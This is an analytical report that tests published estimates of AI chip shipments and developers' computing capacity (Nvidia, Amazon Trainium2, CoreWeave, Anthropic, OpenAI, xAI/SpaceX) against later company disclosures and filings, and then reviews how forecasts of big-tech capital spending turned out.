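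Customers with headquarters in Taiwan accounted for $30.3 billion, or 26%, of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter. The review covers only certain shipments, and Nvidia has not published their value. If Nvidia had to move a tenth of the Taiwanese revenue to a later quarter, the estimate of 1.7 million chips would fall by about 45,000, or less than 3%. Uncertainty about the price of Blackwell Ultra alone can change that estimate by about 15%. As with smuggled chips, a breach of export rules would not change the world total.

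No public evidence so far shows that Nvidia recorded sales that did not happen. A change to the October quarter's revenue in the delayed report would be the clearest sign of a problem. Nvidia plans to file the report within the five-day extension the rules allow, according to *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026).

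## How chip counts compared with later disclosures

Companies occasionally publish how many chips they have sold or installed, which lets analysts check their estimates. Epoch AI's counts of Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips were within about 15% of the company's own figures, but Epoch AI had seen those figures before it published. Its first count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, published before Amazon gave a number, was about 1.8 times too high.

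### What makes a fair test

In a fair test, the analyst publishes the estimate before the company publishes its figure. An analyst who already knows the figure may choose assumptions that lead to it, even without meaning to.

The two numbers must also cover the same product up to the same date and use the same unit. Huang was counting dies when he gave a figure of 6 million Blackwells. An analyst who took them for finished chips would think Epoch AI's estimate was 58% too low instead of 15%.

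A chip count and a company's disclosure have to describe the same stage, because a growing company has made more chips than it has delivered, and its customers have received more than they are running. If the number of delivered chips grows 2.5-fold a year and chips start running one quarter after delivery, an accurate count of delivered chips would be 26% higher than a disclosed count of running chips. Chip designers may not know how large this gap is. Millward (2026), in *Broadcom Q3 Results*, quotes Hock Tan wondering whether customers will deploy Broadcom's chips on time.

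The table compares the main estimates with company figures. A ratio above 1 means the estimate was too high.

| Estimate | Estimated | Company figure | Ratio | Estimate came first? | Likely cause of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips to October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 4.3 million | 4 million | 1.08 | No | Revenue split, rounding |
| Blackwell chips to October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 2.54 million | 3 million | 0.85 | No | Revenue split, prices |
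| Trainium2 chips to the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 2.5 million | Just over 1.4 million | 1.8 | Yes | Too many chips assumed outside two known sites |
| Trainium2 chips to the end of 2025 (based on Morgan Stanley) | 1.38 million | Just over 1.4 million | 0.98 | Yes, in part | Counts chips made, not delivered |
| CoreWeave's 2025 revenue (Epoch AI) | $4.93 billion | $5.1 billion | 0.97 | No | Rental prices |
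| Meta's Hopper purchases in 2024 (Omdia) | 224,000 | 340,000 planned | 0.66 | No | Possibly a part-year count |

### Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips

Huang's figures and Epoch AI's both exclude China and run to October 2025, so they cover the same chips. Epoch AI's total of 6.84 million is 2% below Huang's 7 million because the errors for the two generations partly cancel out. They cancel out less in computing capacity because a Blackwell is about 2.5 times as fast as a Hopper. In H100 equivalents, Epoch AI's total is about 7% below Huang's.

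However, this is only a partial test, because Epoch AI first released its chip data after Huang had spoken, on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. It also raised its assumed Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly because of his figures. Later that month, Epoch AI found a bug that had made its model use higher prices than intended. Fixing the bug pushed its estimate of Hopper chips above Nvidia's disclosed figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed.

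Huang and Epoch AI roughly agree on the number of Hopper chips but disagree on the revenue from them. Huang said the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, while Epoch AI's model attributes about $126 billion to them. At Huang's average price, $126 billion would imply about 5 million chips, 25% more than he reported. The model's count is close to 4 million only because it uses an average price of about $29,000. Some of the extra revenue may have come from server parts or from the L40, a lower-grade chip that the model leaves out, but Epoch AI doubts that L40 sales came close to $20 billion.

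The Blackwell figure is a better test because Epoch AI doesn't describe a similar adjustment to its Blackwell prices. Rounding can't explain the gap, because Epoch AI's 2.54 million chips contain 5.1 million dies, which Huang would have rounded to 5 million, not 6 million.

Lower prices alone are also unlikely to explain the difference. For the same revenue to cover 3 million chips, the average price would have to be 15% lower, which means about $31,500 for the first version and $36,500 for Blackwell Ultra. Both prices are below Epoch AI's ranges. Cheaper versions sold outside full racks could account for part of the difference.

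A different split of revenue between the generations fits better. Moving about $18 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would give 3 million Blackwells and 3.7 million Hoppers, and would cut Hopper revenue to $108 billion, much closer to Huang's $100 billion. Epoch AI considered this explanation but noted that Nvidia's remarks about the split were fairly specific.

If the model still undercounts Blackwells by 15%, Nvidia sold about 1.7 million Blackwell Ultras in the October 2026 quarter instead of 1.45 million. That would bring the total to about 2 million chips and close roughly a quarter of the gap between the revenue-based count and the 2.8 million chips that packaging capacity allowed.

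### Amazon's Trainium2

Trainium2 is the fairest test of Epoch AI's chip counts. Epoch published its estimate of 2.5 million chips in early January 2026, and Amazon gave its own figure on 5 February. The wording and date of Amazon's figure leave some doubt, but far too little to explain the error in Epoch's estimate.

Epoch AI had started from the two data centers built for Anthropic, which it estimated held 1.03 million Trainium2 chips. It then had to judge how many were elsewhere. For each total, the table shows what share of all Trainium2 chips would be at the two sites.

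| Total | Trainium2 chips | Share at the two sites |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's first estimate | 2.5 million | 41% |
| Epoch AI's later model of the same evidence | 1.9 million | 54% |
| Amazon's disclosure | 1.4 million | 74% |

The later model comes close to Amazon's figure, with a total of 1.35 million chips, only at the top of both its ranges, where Anthropic uses 90% of all Trainium2 chips and has 85% of its share at the two sites. Either Anthropic was using almost all Trainium2 chips, mostly at these sites, or the sites held fewer chips than Epoch AI thought. At the middle of both ranges, Amazon's total would imply about 814,000 chips at the two sites. That is possible, since Amazon had confirmed only "nearly" 500,000 at the Indiana site in October, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for Mississippi ran from 190,000 to 540,000.

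Amazon's Trainium2 revenue grew by 150% from the previous quarter in the third quarter of 2025, so about 60% of that quarter's revenue was new. The growth came just after the Indiana and Mississippi sites began to fill up, which suggests that those sites held most of the chips.

A forecast by Morgan Stanley, made almost a year earlier, came much closer. In February 2025, the bank used TSMC's allocation of packaging capacity to predict that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis's data suggest that production in 2025 was about four times as high as in 2024, which adds 275,000 chips:

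1.1 million + 1.1 million ÷ 4 = 1.38 million

The forecast is within 2% of Amazon's figure, but it counts chips made, some of which would not have reached Amazon by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received about 650,000 Trainium2 chips in the second half of 2025. If delivery took eight weeks, as assumed earlier for Nvidia, about 200,000 more were still in transit. TSMC would then have made about 1.6 million, and the forecast would be 14% too low.

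Morgan Stanley started from an estimate of the whole supply, so it didn't have to guess Anthropic's share. Epoch AI had to scale up from two sites, which turned small errors in the shares into large errors in the total. Morgan Stanley also forecast 180,000 Trainium3 chips for 2025. Amazon gave no number for these chips in its February results, and Epoch AI left them out of its count.

The mistake had a small effect on the world total. The 1.1 million chips that Epoch AI removed in March were equivalent to about 730,000 H100s, or 5% of the 15 million it had announced in January. The same mistake would have a much larger effect on an estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity.

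### CoreWeave's revenue

Epoch AI's model of CoreWeave's fleet uses the company's chip counts for 2023 and 2024 as inputs, so those counts can't be used to test it. Epoch AI instead checked its estimate for 2025 against revenue. It assumed that Hopper chips rent for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, and that customers rent them 80% of the time. This gave an estimated revenue of $4.93 billion, with a 90% interval of $4.65 billion to $5.23 billion. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion, which is within that interval.

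The check is a weak test of how many chips CoreWeave added in 2025. On the same assumptions, the 250,000 chips it already had would bring in $3.5 billion in a full year, about 70% of the modelled revenue. The new chips account for only about $1.4 billion, partly because more than half of the year's new power capacity arrived in the last quarter. Cutting the number of new chips by 20% would lower the modelled revenue by less than $0.3 billion, and raising the rent for Hopper chips from $2.00 to $2.20 would more than offset that.

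Analysts predicted CoreWeave's revenue just as well without counting chips. In July 2025, their average forecast was $5 billion, according to *CoreWeave's revenue set to soar as demand for AI infrastructure booms* (Chaurasia and Shaikh, 2025). CoreWeave's own forecast was much less accurate. In the autumn of 2024, it had told private investors to expect $8 billion, according to *CoreWeave Faces Reality Check on Bullish Growth Forecasts* (Weinberg).

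### Omdia's customer counts and Meta's plan

Omdia estimates how many chips individual companies buy, but those companies rarely publish comparable figures. The closest available comparison is between Meta's 2024 plan for 340,000 Hopper chips and Omdia's estimate of 224,000. Epoch AI's figures give Meta an 11% share of about 2.7 million Hoppers, or roughly 300,000.

Meta never confirmed that it carried out the plan, so the gap may not mean that Omdia was wrong. Omdia may also have counted only part of the year. Epoch AI suspects this because Omdia's total for Nvidia is well below Epoch's. If Omdia's figure covered nine months and Meta bought chips at a steady rate, Meta would have bought 255,000 by then under the plan, and Omdia's figure would be only 12% lower.

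Omdia's counts are not always low. PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* reports Omdia's estimate that Nvidia sold 500,000 H100s in one quarter of 2023. PC Gamer thought this "all adds up" because 500,000 chips at $20,000 to $40,000 each would cost $10 billion to $20 billion, and Nvidia's data-center revenue was $14.5 billion. At those prices, any count from about 360,000 to 725,000 would have been consistent with that revenue.

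A stricter check suggests that 500,000 was too high. Networking made up about 18% of data-center revenue that year, which leaves $11.9 billion for computing. Even if all of that came from H100s, 500,000 of them would have sold for an average of only $23,800 each, well below Epoch AI's range of $27,000 to $35,000. If about a fifth of computing revenue came from versions for China, as Epoch AI estimates, the average falls to $19,000.

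Omdia's estimate that Amazon installed 1.3 million of its own Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024 also looks high. Epoch AI estimates that about 300,000 of these were Trainium2, which leaves 1 million older chips, but SemiAnalysis's production data imply only about 200,000 older chips. Amazon's disclosure covers only Trainium2, so it doesn't resolve the difference. The older chips are slow enough that even 1 million of them would provide only about a fifth of the computing capacity of Amazon's custom chips.

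Omdia's counts are therefore more useful for comparing customers with each other than for estimating totals.

### Huawei and Cambricon

Huawei does not publish its Ascend sales, so analysts can only compare their estimates with each other. Bloomberg put 2025 output of the newer 910C at about 300,000, close to Bernstein's figure and half of Epoch AI's. The gap adds to the doubts about Epoch AI's reliance on SemiAnalysis.

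If Bloomberg was right about the 910C and Epoch AI was right about the older 910B, Huawei's 2025 output was equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, far below Epoch AI's 90% interval. The interval seems to account for uncertainty about the chips' speed and modest errors in the count, but not for a large error by SemiAnalysis.

Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei sold everything it made, but warns that this may be wrong. Sales figures disclosed later could therefore be lower than a correct estimate of production.

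For Cambricon, a much smaller company, analysts' estimates for 2024 were within 4% of the production implied by its 2025 annual report, if nearly all of that production was its main AI chip.

### Figures published since mid-2026

Nvidia, Amazon and Google have since given investors new figures about their chips, but many of these measure money or orders. For example, the Vera Rubin revenue that Shilov reports can improve an estimate of the number of chips but can't confirm it.

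TweakTown's *Amazon triples its NVIDIA AI GPU order to 3 million chips* (2026) reports that in August Amazon added 2 million chips to an earlier order, with deliveries running through 2028. Spread evenly from April 2026, the full 3 million comes to about 273,000 chips a quarter. That would be 16% of Nvidia's estimated sales in the October quarter, compared with the 9% share that Epoch AI gave Amazon for 2025. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Amazon's share would still be 9% if Nvidia's sales averaged 3 million chips a quarter over the period. An analyst would need yearly delivery figures to test chip estimates against the order.

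*Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. This is very close to the 810,000 calculated earlier, but the two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI's TPU method also starts from Broadcom's revenue.

Google's statement about the size of its TPU business cannot be meaningfully converted into a number of chips by using Amazon's revenue. *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said in September that its TPU business was twice as large as that of the nearest rival hyperscaler. If that rival is Amazon, whose chip business had passed $25 billion a year according to *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026), Google's would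 be worth about $50 billion. Dividing that by $12,000 gives 4.2 million TPUs a year, which looks plausible next to 800,000 a quarter, but Amazon's figure includes rent and ordinary processors.

Other disclosures show what a count has wrongly included or left out. *Nvidia has shipped ‘hundreds of thousands of Grace standalone servers’* (Roach, 2026) describes sales of servers built around Nvidia's ordinary processor, without AI chips. Nvidia's computing revenue includes its ordinary processors, so a revenue-based model can count these sales as AI chips. If Nvidia had sold 300,000 such servers at $15,000 each (an invented price), the $4.5 billion would add 100,000 nonexistent Blackwell Ultras to the count. Removing them would lower Epoch AI's Blackwell estimate, which is already below Huang's figure, so they do not explain the gap.

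Epoch AI doesn't count Meta's own MTIA chips, although Meta said in March 2026 that it had installed "hundreds of thousands" of them. Most are probably early versions with a small fraction of an H100's speed, so leaving them out lowers the chip count much more than the estimate of computing capacity.

### Which methods did best

Estimates based on a company's total revenue or total supply came closer to the disclosed figures than the one scaled up from two data centers. Epoch AI's Nvidia counts were within 15%, and the Morgan Stanley forecast was within about 14% even after allowing for chips in transit. Both results are weaker evidence for the methods than they seem. Epoch AI fitted its Hopper prices partly to the disclosed count, and it cited Morgan Stanley's forecast after Amazon's disclosure, when an accurate forecast was more likely to attract attention.

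The intervals have not been tested much either. Epoch AI says most of its intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the median. Intervals that wide would include Huang's figures for Hopper and Blackwell, and CoreWeave's revenue fell within the interval Epoch AI stated for it, but Epoch AI knew all three numbers in advance. An interval that wide around the first Trainium2 estimate would run from 1.7 million to 3.8 million and exclude Amazon's figure. The later Trainium2 model's interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million just includes that figure, but Epoch AI published the model after the disclosure.

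A 90% interval should miss one time in ten, so one miss doesn't prove that the intervals are too narrow. Epoch AI's other corrections are a further reason for caution, because an interval based on uncertain prices would not cover the mistakes behind them. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU computing capacity by 36% after experts advised it on which TPU versions Google was buying, although the number of chips rose by only 5%. In April, it removed about 1 million H100e, or 5% of the world total, because it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice in its ownership data.

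A factor of 1.5 either way is therefore better treated as the minimum uncertainty for chips whose makers have never published a count. The estimate of 800,000 TPUs is now on record, so a shipment figure from Google or Broadcom for the same quarter would provide a second fair test.

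## How estimates of developers' computing compared with later filings

Press reports of Anthropic's computing costs were close to the figures it later filed. They put the 2025 bill at $6.8 billion, 7% below the $7.33 billion in its accounts. Analysts made larger errors when they estimated the number of chips from costs or power, because they had to assume prices and work out which chips and dates a figure covered.

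The table compares the main estimates with later figures. As before, a ratio above 1 means the estimate was too high.

| Quantity | Estimate | Later figure | Ratio | Estimate came first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's power, end of 2024 (from its spending) | 0.79 gigawatts | 0.6 gigawatts | 1.3 | No |
| OpenAI's power, end of 2025 (from its spending) | 1.8 gigawatts | 1.9 gigawatts | 0.94 | No |
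| Anthropic's computing costs, 2024 (late-2024 estimate) | $2 billion | About $2.4 billion | 0.8 | Yes |
| Anthropic's computing costs, 2024 (press report) | $2.5 billion | About $2.4 billion | 1.02 | Yes |
| Anthropic's computing costs, 2025 (press report) | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 0.93 | Yes |
| Anthropic's computing costs, April to June 2026 (press report) | About $6 billion | $5.6 billion | 1.08 | Yes |
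| xAI's Blackwell chips, end of 2025 (late-2024 forecast) | 200,000–400,000 | 140,000 | 1.4–2.9 | Yes |

Epoch AI derived chip counts from OpenAI's spending. The first two rows show those counts converted to power, the unit OpenAI used in its disclosure.

### OpenAI's power and its bills

Before OpenAI published its power capacity, outsiders could estimate its computing from its suppliers' chips or from its reported costs. A public estimate from late 2024 put the fleet of Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier, at 750,000 to 900,000 H100e at the end of that year. The 0.6 gigawatts OpenAI later published converts to about 384,000 H100e, or 43% to 51% of Microsoft's total. An analyst who treated Microsoft's whole fleet as OpenAI's would have counted about twice as many chips as OpenAI was using.

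Press reports at the time put OpenAI's 2024 computing costs at $3 billion for training and $4 billion for serving users. The total is within 3% of the $6.8 billion that Epoch AI later used, but research and training made up 43% of the total in the press reports and 74% in Epoch AI's figures. The early reports were therefore a good guide to OpenAI's total computing costs but not to how much of that went to research.

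Converting the bill into a number of chips added a larger error. At $2 per H100-hour, a price analysts used at the time, $7 billion would rent 400,000 H100s all year. If OpenAI's power grew steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts during 2024, it averaged about 0.36 gigawatts, enough for 250,000 H100s. The estimate of the average fleet would have been 60% too high, even though the estimated bill was almost right. OpenAI was either paying about $3.10 per H100-hour or spending some of the money on other things.

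By coincidence, 400,000 is close to the number of H100e that OpenAI had at the end of the year. The low price raised the count, and using the full-year bill instead of the year-end rate lowered it by about the same amount.

OpenAI's figure for 2023 is a less useful test because it is rounded, so 0.2 gigawatts could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25. Exactly 0.2 gigawatts would power about 138,000 H100s or 216,000 of the older and much slower A100s. The late-2024 estimate was that Microsoft had about 150,000 H100s at the end of 2023, so OpenAI probably still relied heavily on A100s.

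Before its September 2026 release, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's running AI capacity at the end of 2025. The September estimate of 1.74 million H100e agrees with this, at 11% to 15% of the 12 million to 16 million H100e running worldwide. Both estimates came after OpenAI's disclosure, so their agreement does not test the accuracy of either.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through a leak that the *Financial Times* verified. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI had $34 billion of costs and paid close to half of that to Microsoft. Press reports had put OpenAI's spending on cloud computing from all suppliers, including Oracle and CoreWeave, at roughly the same amount, $16.3 billion. Either the payments to Microsoft covered more than computing, or the reported cloud bill was too low. If the actual bill was 10% higher than reported, the spending-based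 estimate for the end of 2025 would rise from 1.64 million to 1.8 million H100e, slightly above the power-based estimate.

### Anthropic's costs, quarter by quarter

Anthropic reports a single line for "compute and infrastructure". The 2025 total, from a draft of the filing that Reuters reviewed, was $7.33 billion, three times the 2024 figure (Dina 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). Sacra's *Anthropic* adds nine-month totals from the amended S-1, and EconoTimes gives half-year totals. Subtracting these totals from one another gives quarterly costs for almost two years.

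| Period | Billions of dollars | How calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 2.4 | One third of the 2025 total |
| January to March 2025 | 0.94 | $376 million of revenue × $2.51 of computing per dollar |
| April to June 2025 | 1.39 | Half-year total minus first quarter |
| July to September 2025 | 2.05 | Nine-month total minus half-year total |
| October to December 2025 | 2.95 | Full-year total minus nine-month total |
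| January to March 2026 | 3.4 | Half-year total minus second quarter |
| April to June 2026 | 5.6 | Reported |
| July to September 2026 | 9.86 | Reported |

The first-quarter ratio is from Parekh. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is the least reliable, because it combines a total from the draft with one from the later amendment. It would be wrong if Anthropic changed the annual total between the two.

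Epoch AI allowed for a 20% error either way in the press figures, and both figures were well within that range. The 7% gap for 2025 could be because the definitions differ, since Anthropic's line item includes infrastructure and the press reports described cloud computing.

The late-2024 estimate that Anthropic would spend $2 billion on computing that year was about 18% too low. It started from reports that Anthropic would lose about $2 billion on revenue in the high hundreds of millions. If revenue was $800 million, total costs would have been $2.8 billion, with computing making up 71%. Anthropic actually had revenue of $386 million and an operating loss of $2.98 billion, so its costs were about $3.4 billion, with computing making up 73%. The assumption about computing's share was nearly right, and most of the error came from reports that understated the loss.

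Anthropic's filing also suggests that serving customers did take a smaller share of its computing in 2026. Kahn gives the cost of serving customers as $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 135% from a year earlier, which implies about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. This cost therefore fell from about 44% of the compute and infrastructure expense to 27%. The earlier share is close to the 40% that press reports gave for the whole of 2025. Both shares may be slightly high if the cost of serving customers includes anything besides computing.

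The same article gives $9.7 billion for research computing in the first half of 2026. That figure must include other costs, because it exceeds the company's entire compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion.

### Recomputing Anthropic's chips

Epoch AI released its estimates of developers' computing on 3 September 2026, almost eight weeks before Anthropic's S-1 became public. The filing is therefore a fair test of the inputs Epoch used for Anthropic, and it also provides better inputs.

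For the end of 2024, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, that gave 209,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000. Anthropic's quarterly costs grew by a factor of about 1.47 from the first quarter of 2025 to the second. If they had been growing at the same pace since the start of January, the rate at the end of 2024 was:

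$0.94 billion × 4 × ln(1.47) ÷ (1.47 − 1) = $3.1 billion a year

At the same rental price, this pays for about 181,000 H100e, 13% fewer than the original estimate. If spending grew more slowly in early 2025, the rate was higher, but unless spending fell, it was at most the first quarter's average of $3.8 billion, which pays for about 221,000 H100e. The original estimate is between the two figures, so the filing gives little reason to change it.

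Epoch AI based its estimate of 1.19 million H100e for the end of 2025 on power, so Anthropic's costs do not directly affect it, but they do make it easier to believe. Averaging the quarters on either side of the new year gives a spending rate of about $12.7 billion a year, 18% higher than the $10.8 billion calculated earlier from press reports. Slightly less than half of the difference comes from the higher annual total. The rest comes from timing, because 40% of the year's costs fell in the last quarter, compared with about 35% if spending had grown steadily.

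Anthropic would have had to pay about $1.22 per H100e-hour to rent 1.19 million H100e for $12.7 billion a year, rather than the $1.03 implied by the press figures. At SemiAnalysis's long-term prices of $1.30 to $1.60, it could have rented between 910,000 and 1.1 million H100e for the same money. Those prices are for Nvidia chips, and Anthropic also used cheaper ones, so the original estimate is still plausible, though a somewhat lower one would fit the accounts at least as well.

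The $1.22 price is too low for later quarters, because about $5 billion of the $9.86 billion that Anthropic spent in July to September 2026 went on expensive short-term computing. Its agreement with SpaceX gives an idea of what that computing costs. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 GPUs, which provide about 516,000 H100e if those outside Colossus 1 are Blackwells. That is about $3.30 per H100e-hour.

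| Part of the quarter's costs | Billions of dollars | Price per H100e-hour | Average H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term computing | 5.0 | $3.30 | 690,000 |
| Everything else | 4.9 | $1.22 | 1.8 million |
| Total | 9.9 | | 2.5 million |
| Total at the 2025 price | 9.9 | $1.22 | 3.7 million |

An analyst who used the 2025 price throughout would overestimate the number of chips by almost 50%, even if the spending figure were exact. The $3.30 price is uncertain because SpaceX may not have supplied all of the short-term computing.

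### Did Anthropic have 1.4 gigawatts?

OpenAI estimated Anthropic's computing capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in a memo to investors. In the same memo, it argued that spending more on infrastructure would lower its costs and attract customers, so it had a motive to understate Anthropic's capacity. Anthropic responded by pointing to future capacity from Google and Broadcom, according to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*.

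Anthropic's costs suggest that the estimate of 1.4 gigawatts is more likely to be too high than too low. If Anthropic spent $12.7 billion a year on 1.4 gigawatts, it paid $9.1 billion per gigawatt, 29% less than OpenAI appeared to be paying. At OpenAI's price, Anthropic would have had only about 1 gigawatt. Some discount is likely, though. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's TPU v7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, which has a similar speed.

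Data centers offer a separate check. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana site held 700,000 Trainium2 chips, which would draw about 610 megawatts at 871 watts each. The Mississippi site would add about 265 megawatts, leaving roughly 525 megawatts for all of Anthropic's other chips. That is reasonable for a company that also rented large numbers of TPUs and Nvidia chips. However, Amazon's own count of Trainium2 chips suggests that the two sites may have held fewer.

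Peterson (2026), of the investment research firm 22V Research, made a higher estimate, that Anthropic had 2 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026. This would be slightly more than OpenAI had, at half the cost per gigawatt. Peterson based the figure on Anthropic's deals, so it may include capacity that was not yet running. It could also include cooling and other building loads. If these add 40% to the power drawn by computing equipment, a total of 2 gigawatts means about 1.4 gigawatts of IT power.

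A range of 1 to 1.4 gigawatts fits the costs best. That is 865,000 to 1.2 million H100e at Epoch AI's figure of 865 H100e per megawatt.

### SpaceX's filing and the Colossus sites

SpaceX published its S-1 in May 2026, before Epoch AI released its estimate for the company's AI lab. Epoch's estimate uses SpaceX's own statements about its chips, so the filing can't be used to check it. The filing is more useful for checking older forecasts.

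In late 2024, Elon Musk said that xAI would have 300,000 Blackwells running by the summer of 2025. The public estimate from that time allowed for some exaggeration and predicted 200,000 to 400,000 by the end of 2025. xAI had about 140,000 by then and passed 200,000 only around April 2026. The estimate relied on Musk's timetable, and its range, though wide, was still too high because of the delay.

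The same estimate treated the 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 as xAI's main fleet at the end of 2024. Epoch AI now puts the site at about 167,000 H100e at that time, because xAI was already installing another 100,000 chips. Including rented computing and smaller sites, Epoch AI puts xAI's total at 203,000 H100e, so counting only the completed first phase would have missed about half of the fleet.

SpaceX said in its S-1 that Colossus 1 and 2 together provided about 1 gigawatt. The next table shows an estimate of the IT power the known chips would draw after the second phase of Colossus 2 opened.

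| Site and chips | Number | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Hopper | 200,000 | 291 megawatts | 200,000 |
| Colossus 1, Blackwell | 30,000 | 63 megawatts | 76,000 |
| Colossus 2, first phase, Blackwell | 110,000 | 230 megawatts | 278,000 |
| Colossus 2, second phase, Blackwell Ultra | 110,000 | 244 megawatts | 278,000 |
| Total | 450,000 | 827 megawatts | 832,000 |

The 1 gigawatt is 21% more than the chips would draw. Cooling and other building loads could explain the difference, or SpaceX may have had power ready for chips it had not installed. An analyst who assumed the whole gigawatt was IT power would estimate about 1 million H100e instead of 832,000.

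The date of a figure matters even more. SpaceX later gave the same 1 gigawatt as its capacity on 31 March 2026, but it published no figure for the end of 2025. The second phase of Colossus 2 probably opened between those dates. Using the March figure for December would give 832,000 H100e, 50% more than the 554,000 that were almost certainly running then.

SpaceX's accounts are harder to convert into chips. They show that depreciation on GPUs rose by $1.673 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 added roughly $300 million in 2024, which makes about $2 billion of depreciation in 2025. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, this would correspond to an average of 197,000 chips if SpaceX depreciates them over four years, 247,000 over five years or 296,000 over six. The sites held an average of about 240,000, if the 30,000 Blackwells at Colossus 1 arrived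 halfway through the year. The accounts are therefore consistent with the known chips, but nobody could have calculated the number from them without the useful life and the price.

SpaceX also reports rented computing together with other infrastructure costs, which rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025. At $2 per H100e-hour, the whole increase would have paid for about 103,000 H100e of cloud computing. Much of the money probably went on running Colossus, so Epoch AI assumes a middle value of 61,000 H100e for rented computing and smaller sites. A 50% error in that figure would change the lab's total by no more than about 5%.

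SpaceX's AI division includes the social network X as well as xAI. The division's cost of revenue was about $1.7 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI thinks most of that was for running X. Treating the whole amount as the cost of serving xAI's models would greatly overstate the lab's computing.

By mid-2026, the two sites had grown to about 1.4 million H100e. Epoch AI subtracts Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents, and attributes the remaining 1.1 million or so to SpaceX's own lab. But Anthropic's agreement covers about 95,000 more GPUs than Colossus 1 contains. If these are Blackwells at Colossus 2, the lab's share falls to about 880,000 once SpaceX has supplied them all. Google's rental of 110,000 chips from October would reduce that share by about another 280,000 H100e, although SpaceX was still expanding the site.

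### Google DeepMind and Meta's lab

Alphabet and Meta have not published how much computing their AI labs use, so neither estimate can be tested. The width of Epoch AI's intervals for the end of 2024 indicates roughly how much a disclosure narrows an estimate.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 276,000–485,000 | 1.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 214,000–775,000 | 3.6 |
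| Meta's AI lab | 248,000 | 124,000–480,000 | 3.9 |

Alphabet's newer accounts do little to narrow the range of estimates for DeepMind's computing. The expense line that includes DeepMind's research was $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of about $22 billion a year, which is 29% above the 2025 total. The increase could come from hiring more researchers, using more chips or both.

Meta has disclosed more about its total chip fleet than about its AI lab's share of it. It forecast 600,000 H100e for the end of 2024, and Epoch AI estimates it owned 603,000 H100e of Nvidia chips. The close match is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate, because Epoch knew the forecast and Meta's AMD chips would bring its total to about 829,000. Meta also said it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train frontier models. That is 18% of the 562,000 H100e that Epoch estimates were running,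 so the lab's share was probably at least that large and could have been larger. Meta may not have used the whole cluster for one model. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s.

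## How forecasts of spending and chip supply turned out

At the start of 2024, 2025 and 2026, Wall Street analysts underestimated the largest technology companies' capital spending by about a quarter. The companies' own forecasts were closer but also too low. One widely read projection of the world's AI chips has been nearly right so far, partly because its errors cancelled out.

### The January 2026 consensus

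On 26 January 2026, the consensus (the average of analysts' forecasts) was that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft would together have almost $500 billion of capital spending that year, according to *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview* (Otto, 2026). By late April, guidance for four of these companies (all but Apple) added up to as much as $725 billion, and after October it was $720 billion to $740 billion.

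Comparing these totals directly is misleading because they measure different things. The consensus includes Apple, which spends relatively little on AI. It also put the five companies' 2025 spending at $383 billion, less than the $416 billion that Fitzgerald's measure gives for just four of them. Finance leases probably explain most of that difference, since Microsoft alone had $29 billion of them in 2025, according to Platformonomics.

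Comparing growth rates avoids most of the problem. The consensus implied growth of about 30% in 2026, which would take the four companies' spending from $416 billion to $543 billion. The midpoint of their October guidance, $730 billion, is 34% higher than that. Goldman Sachs figures quoted in Finviz's *AI Overdrive* also imply that analysts expected growth of about 31% before the companies reported their results that winter.

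The next table breaks down the gap, using the midpoint of each company's guidance. Microsoft gave no guidance for the calendar year at the time, so the table uses Fitzgerald's January estimate instead.

| Step | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| January consensus, adjusted to the four companies | 543 |
| Larger plans announced in January and February | +102 |
| Microsoft: higher component prices | +25 |
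| Microsoft: other increases | +25 |
| Amazon: later increase | +20 |
| Alphabet and Meta: later increases | +35 |
| Microsoft: change in lease accounting | −15 |
| Microsoft: late capacity from other companies | −5 |
| October guidance | 730 |

More than half of the $187 billion gap opened within about ten days, as the companies announced their plans for the year. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon cited higher memory costs as a reason for its later increase. If memory costs explain the whole increase, known price rises account for $45 billion, or 24% of the gap. The true share could be higher, because the first plans may already have allowed for more expensive components, and Alphabet's and Meta's increases may also partly reflect higher prices.

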